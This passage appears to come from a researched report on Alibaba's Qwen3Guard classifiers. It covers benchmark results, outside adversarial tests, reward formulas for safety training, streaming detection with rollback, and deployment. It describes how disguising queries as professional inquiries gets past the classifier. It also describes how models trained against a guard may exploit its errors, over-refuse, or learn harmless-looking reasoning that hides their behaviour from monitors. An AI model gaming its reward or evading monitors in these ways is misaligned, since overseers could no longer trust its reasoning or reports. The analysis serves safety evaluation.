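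On Chinese prompts, the team reports an average of 85.1 for the 8B model, using its better mode for each test, and 68.4 for PolyGuard. Most of this 16.7-point lead comes from one of the three tests, PolST, an in-house collection on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on PolST and PolyGuard scored 48.3, while the other competitors scored between 5.7 and 19.8. Without PolST, the lead shrinks to 4.9 points, and it disappears if Qwen3Guard is scored only in strict mode.

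The very low scores on PolST probably reflect a difference in policy more than poor detection. The team labelled 862 of the 1,412 prompts harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 76. A guard model that scores below 20 must have let through most of the prompts the team labelled harmful, perhaps because its developers never meant it to block them.

### The case for two modes

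The team defends its scoring by arguing that the benchmarks disagree. Borderline prompts are labelled unsafe much more readily in Aegis than in OpenAI Moderation, so no guard model with a single threshold can match both. WildGuard, for example, fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. The team suggests that some benchmark creators want to stop risky prompts at the start, while others let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer safely. This would explain why the choice of mode matters less for responses, since the guard model can judge the answer itself.

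The team trained one version of the 4B model with the third verdict, the controversial label, and one without it. On ToxicChat, the score rose from 71.1 without the label to 80.9 with it in loose mode, and on Aegis it rose from 86.1 to 90.9 in strict mode. But averaged over all seven English prompt benchmarks, the version without the label scored 85.8, slightly more than the other version's 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The label therefore did not make the classifier more accurate overall at a fixed setting, but it is useful because an operator who knows which policy to apply can choose the matching mode.

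Which mode works better depends on the test. On RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts in 40 languages, the 8B model averages 85.0 in strict mode and about 49 in loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a later guard model, reports a different multilingual comparison in which the same classifier averages 78.9 in strict mode and 87.1 in loose mode. An operator who relied on either result alone could pick the wrong mode for its users, so it would be better to try both on a labeled sample of real traffic.

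### Outside tests and known weaknesses

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen was the most accurate, classifying 85.3% correctly. But its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 new ones written for the study. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, though the gap for one of IBM's was only 6.5 percentage points.

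Young suggests that public test prompts had leaked into the guard models' training data, which would inflate their benchmark scores. This is an inference, because the study did not examine any training data. The new prompts may instead have been harder. They were also nearly all harmful, whereas the public set contained hundreds of harmless prompts that even a weak filter would allow. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, which is too small to explain the drop. The sources listed in the study add up to 1,545 prompts, which does not match its stated total.

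*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger test, a benchmark in 13 language settings built from laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. The 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 score of 61 on simple queries. Rewriting the queries to look like legitimate professional inquiries lowered the score to 8, because the classifier caught only 4% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 score on responses was 6.

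This failure is partly due to some BABELSAFE rules concerning how organisations develop and deploy AI, which Qwen3Guard's nine categories do not cover. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 84 on the rewritten queries, but the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each one. They also trained their own guard model on data made in the same way as the test. Their results on six older multilingual benchmarks are therefore a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard averaged 69 on those benchmarks and PolyGuard averaged 77.

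The Qwen team had warned of several of these weaknesses. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that attackers may get past the classifier by rephrasing or disguising a request, and that its performance may drop under "sophisticated, targeted attacks". It also says that biases in the training labels may lead the classifier to flag some groups' content too often, and that it cannot adapt to local laws and customs. The false alarms in Taiwan are an example of the last problem. The team gives no measurements of these limitations, so an operator needs outside studies to judge how serious they are.

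The Qwen team does not appear to have released a successor to Qwen3Guard. *PGuard*, a November 2026 paper on another guard model, still used the 2025 version of Qwen3Guard for comparison, although it ran its own method on the newer Qwen3.5 models.

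## How Qwen3Guard is used to train a model and to interrupt its answers

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes two experiments in which the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard for more than checking finished text. Both involved Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that can answer directly or write thinking content first. In one, Qwen3Guard-Gen scored the model's responses during reinforcement learning to make the model safer. In the other, Qwen3Guard-Stream monitored each response as the model wrote it, and the system rewrote passages that looked harmful.

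### Turning verdicts into a reward

The simpler of the team's two reward formulas uses only the labels from the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Gen:

Guard-only reward = 1 if the thinking content and the answer are both safe, and 0 otherwise

A controversial label earns 0, the same as an unsafe one. The weakness of this formula is that refusals are nearly always safe, so a model can get almost full marks by refusing everything. The team's hybrid reward therefore adds a helpfulness score, h, from a separate model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

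- If the thinking content or the answer is unsafe, the reward is min(−10, h).
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is min(−5, h).
- In all other cases, the reward is h.

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. A response with a helpfulness score of 3 earns −10 if it is unsafe, −5 if it is a refusal and 3 if it is neither. Helpfulness therefore cannot offset harm, and a refusal usually scores higher than an unsafe response but lower than a safe attempt to help. The team does not specify whether a controversial response counts as unsafe in this formula.

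Scoring the thinking content could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behavior, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The team did not test for this.

### What the training achieved

The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes both plain and disguised harmful requests. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe. The training algorithm, GSPO, learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, so it learns little when they all get the same verdict. This left 13,700 training samples with thinking and 6,700 without.

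The team then tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen model, and WildGuard, a guard model from outside Alibaba, each judged whether the responses were safe. WildGuard also counted the refusals. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
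| Without thinking: original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Without thinking: guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Without thinking: hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| With thinking: original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| With thinking: guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| With thinking: hybrid reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

Training with the guard-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe, but also almost useless because it refused nearly everything. The hybrid reward produced a somewhat less safe model that refused no more often than the original.

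The hybrid version's safety score depends on the judge. When it answered without thinking, Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of its responses unsafe, while WildGuard rated 1.9% unsafe. The judges agreed about the guard-only version, probably because refusals are easy to grade. They are more likely to disagree when a model helps with part of a harmful request. In the team's example, a user asks how someone might stage a relative's fatal fall as an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original model describes a method, while the trained model gives advice on plot and character, including the use of ambiguous evidence. A strict judge might still rate some of that advice unsafe.

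The team did not use Qwen3Guard as a judge, because a model trained to satisfy a classifier may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Qwen3-235B is only partly independent of Qwen3Guard, because an earlier version helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. WildGuard has no such connection, but it was weaker than Qwen3Guard on most of the team's tests of English responses. The improvement over the original model is large under both judges, so it is more reliable than either judge's exact safety rate.

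The refusal rates are also less reassuring than they look, because they probably cover the whole test set, in which nine out of ten prompts are harmful. The 5.3% rate can't come from the 210 benign prompts alone, since 11 refusals would be 5.2% and 12 would be 5.7%. It therefore mostly reflects how the model handles harmful requests, and the team gives no separate rate for harmless ones. The training and test prompts also come from the same collection, so the experiment does not show how well the model would resist other kinds of attack.

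The team concludes that the hybrid version "retains high general capability". Without thinking, its scores changed little. With thinking, the safer model did worse on reasoning tests. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2, and it lost 2.1 points in mathematics and 0.9 in coding. But its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

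### Use beyond the small model

The team released the hybrid version for download as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. In *Improve model card*, nielsr, a staff member of the hosting site, proposed adding links and search tags to make the model easier to find.

The report describes this training only for Qwen3-4B, and the team does not appear to have said it used the method on any flagship model. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the reward system for the August 2026 flagship ran code, judged text and images against written criteria, and used agents to inspect results. Those criteria could have included safety, and a guard model could have helped apply them, but the article's description does not mention one.

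Other researchers have used Qwen3Guard in this way. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to look up safety rules before it answers. Qwen3Guard supplies two parts of the model's reward. On a harmful prompt, a safe response earns 1.5 points. On a prompt that is only sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying instead of refusing earns another 1.0, so a safe refusal earns a third of what it would on a harmful prompt.

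The Qwen team's hybrid reward penalises refusals on every prompt, even though all its training prompts were harmful. This pushes the model to offer safe help with requests it might do better to decline. Treating those requests separately from the rest avoids this, but someone has to sort the prompts correctly first.

### Judging a response as the model writes it

A chatbot's operator could run Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly as a response grows, but each run would start from the beginning of the response. Checking a 320-token response after every 32 tokens would require processing 1,760 tokens in total. Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it processes each token only once.

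The team built it by attaching two small classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One head classifies the user's whole prompt when the model reaches the prompt's final token. The other classifies the response after every token. Each head estimates how likely the text is to be safe, controversial or unsafe, and which category of harm it belongs to. The operator's software controls what happens next, such as whether to refuse the prompt or cut off the response.

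To train the response head, the team needed to know where each harmful response became harmful, but its training data had only one label per response. It found the turning point automatically, by testing each response one token at a time:

1. Several language models take the response up to that token and write many different continuations.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges each completed response. The token passes this test if at least 85% are unsafe or controversial.
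3. Qwen3-235B reads only the text up to that token, without guessing what comes next, and judges whether it is already unsafe.
4. The first token that meets both conditions marks the start of the harmful content. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and earlier tokens count as safe.

With 20 continuations, for example, 17 would have to be unsafe or controversial. The team chose the 85% threshold because it matched human judgements well in early trials. Some models will turn even an innocent opening into something harmful, so continuations alone would set the turning point too early, and step 3 corrects for this.

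A single odd word can trigger a false alarm, so the team flags a response only when Qwen3Guard classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. If it classifies five tokens as safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, the response is flagged at the fifth.

### Speed and accuracy

Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 score is about two points lower on average than Qwen3Guard-Gen's because it judges incomplete text. The gap is much larger on the test of toxic prompts in 40 languages, where the smallest Stream model scored 64.4 and the smallest Gen model scored 74.8. An operator who chooses the smallest Stream model to save computing power should be wary of using it in less common languages.

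To measure how promptly Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts, the team asked people to mark the first harmful sentence in each of 813 responses. They marked sentences because people seldom agree on the exact token. The classifier's first flag fell within the marked sentence in 86.0% of them. Thinking content is longer and less orderly, and on 569 responses that included it, the classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. The team had removed examples on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining ones were probably easier than real traffic.

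The 86.0% figure was reported without a false alarm rate, and a classifier can always catch more harm by raising more alarms. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tested the smallest Stream model on the same 813 responses with its sensitivity set to give fixed false alarm rates. When they allowed it to flag up to 5% of a set of safe responses, it detected 84.7% of the harmful ones, and its first flag was in the right place in 77.1%. When they allowed only 1%, the figures fell to 61.0% and 43.3%. A popular chatbot handles mostly harmless conversations, so its operator might well need the 1% limit.

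Zibakhsh and colleagues also measured the overhead of running the guard alongside a model of the same size for a single user. Each token took 84% to 89% longer, and the guard needed about 2 GiB of extra memory for long conversations. The relative overhead would be much lower for a small guard running alongside a large model.

Their alternative is a small add-on that reuses the main model's computations. They used Qwen3Guard-Stream to label where harmful content starts in the add-on's training data. At the 5% setting, the add-on detected 83.6% of harmful responses and slowed the model by about 3.5%. In a pilot run without these labels, it detected about as many but typically took 25 tokens to react instead of 5.

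Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *NExT-Guard* that Qwen3Guard-Stream often flags responses too early. They had people mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses, and the 8B version tended to stop a response before that token. They attribute this to the classifier reacting to individual words and ignoring their context. This does not necessarily contradict the team's 86.0% figure, because a flag can fall in the right sentence but still come before the harmful token.

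Fang and colleagues built a streaming guard from Qwen3Guard-Gen without labels on individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into simpler features, and selected about 32 features that were more active on unsafe text than on safe text. The guard stops a response when the combined activity of these features passes a threshold.

They report that the new guard beats the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream by 6.8 points on three sets of prompts. But their scores for Qwen3Guard-Stream closely match the Qwen team's results in loose mode. The team's strict-mode results on the same tests average 90.3, almost level with the new guard's 90.8. The evidence of early stops is therefore more useful to an operator than the claimed lead in accuracy.

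### Rolling back and rewriting

Cutting off a response protects the user but leaves the answer unfinished. The Qwen team therefore combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with *CARE*, its method for repairing harmful drafts.

*CARE* holds back the latest tokens, 40 in this experiment, so that it can delete them before the user sees them. If the guard flags a problem, the system deletes those tokens and returns the model to its earlier state. It then has the model criticise its draft, beginning with the words "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism replaces the deleted text and steers what follows. The system can try up to five times.

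On the same safety test, this raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate from 47.5% to 85.7% without thinking and from 43.8% to 72.0% with thinking, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. WildGuard again gave higher rates, 95.7% and 88.9%. The result without thinking is close to the hybrid reward's 86.5% and did not require retraining the model, but the hybrid reward did 11 points better with thinking. The team reports no refusal rate for this experiment, which matters because a model that starts by apologising may often go on to refuse.

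Users waited for an average of 70 tokens without thinking and 101 with it. *CARE* defines this measure to include the 40 tokens that the system holds back at the start of every response. If the team counted the same way, the model rewrote about 0.75 passages per response without thinking and 1.5 with it. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would probably see fewer rewrites.

The original experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B, suggests that rolling back matters more for safety than self-criticism does. With self-criticism, 4.53% of responses were harmful, compared with 12.28% for the unaided model. Replacing self-criticism with an older technique, which steers the model away from the word choices of an unsafe model, gave almost the same rate, 4.57%. Answers were better with self-criticism, though, and beat GPT-4o's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 50% for the older technique.

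### Who runs the guard

Safety training changed the weights of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, so everyone who downloads the model gets the effects of that training. Users can still choose the ordinary Qwen3-4B or retrain the safer version. Qwen3Guard-Stream and *CARE* are separate from the model and work only if the person running it also installs them. They suit a company that wants to keep its customers from getting harmful answers, but they don't stop someone who downloads a model to get such answers.

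Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3Guard*, describes the company's AI Guardrails service as "powered by Qwen3Guard technology". On Model Studio, where customers pay to use Qwen and other models, Alibaba Cloud recommends Qwen3Guard-based checks for both prompts and responses, but they are optional. Customers have to activate the service, request the checks in their calls to the model and pay by the token. They can switch off most risk labels, but not some "red-line" ones. The labels go well beyond Qwen3Guard's nine categories and include political figures, several religions and superstition, so the service probably combines the classifier with other filters.

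Customers who host their own models can use Qwen3Guard-Gen on another Alibaba platform, PAI, though PAI's guardrail feature is available only in the Shanghai region. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection* explains how to replace risky answers with a stock apology and how to train the classifier further on a customer's own examples, which could add a rule that Qwen3Guard lacks. The guide's sample data needs care because it labels an assistant's ordinary self-introduction as a refusal.

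Outside Alibaba, API7's *Qwen3Guard Guardrails* explains how to connect the classifier to API7's AI gateway, software that passes requests to AI models. Customers have to run Qwen3Guard themselves and connect it with a short script. These guides are good evidence that companies can deploy Qwen3Guard, but they don't include figures on how many do.

Mozilla.ai has added the streaming version to its open-source guardrail library. According to the library's documentation, *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the software feeds a finished response to the classifier token by token and reports the worst verdict. It therefore can't stop a response early, which is the main advantage of the streaming version. It also appears to fail a whole response if a single token is flagged, without the two-token rule that the Qwen team added to prevent false alarms.
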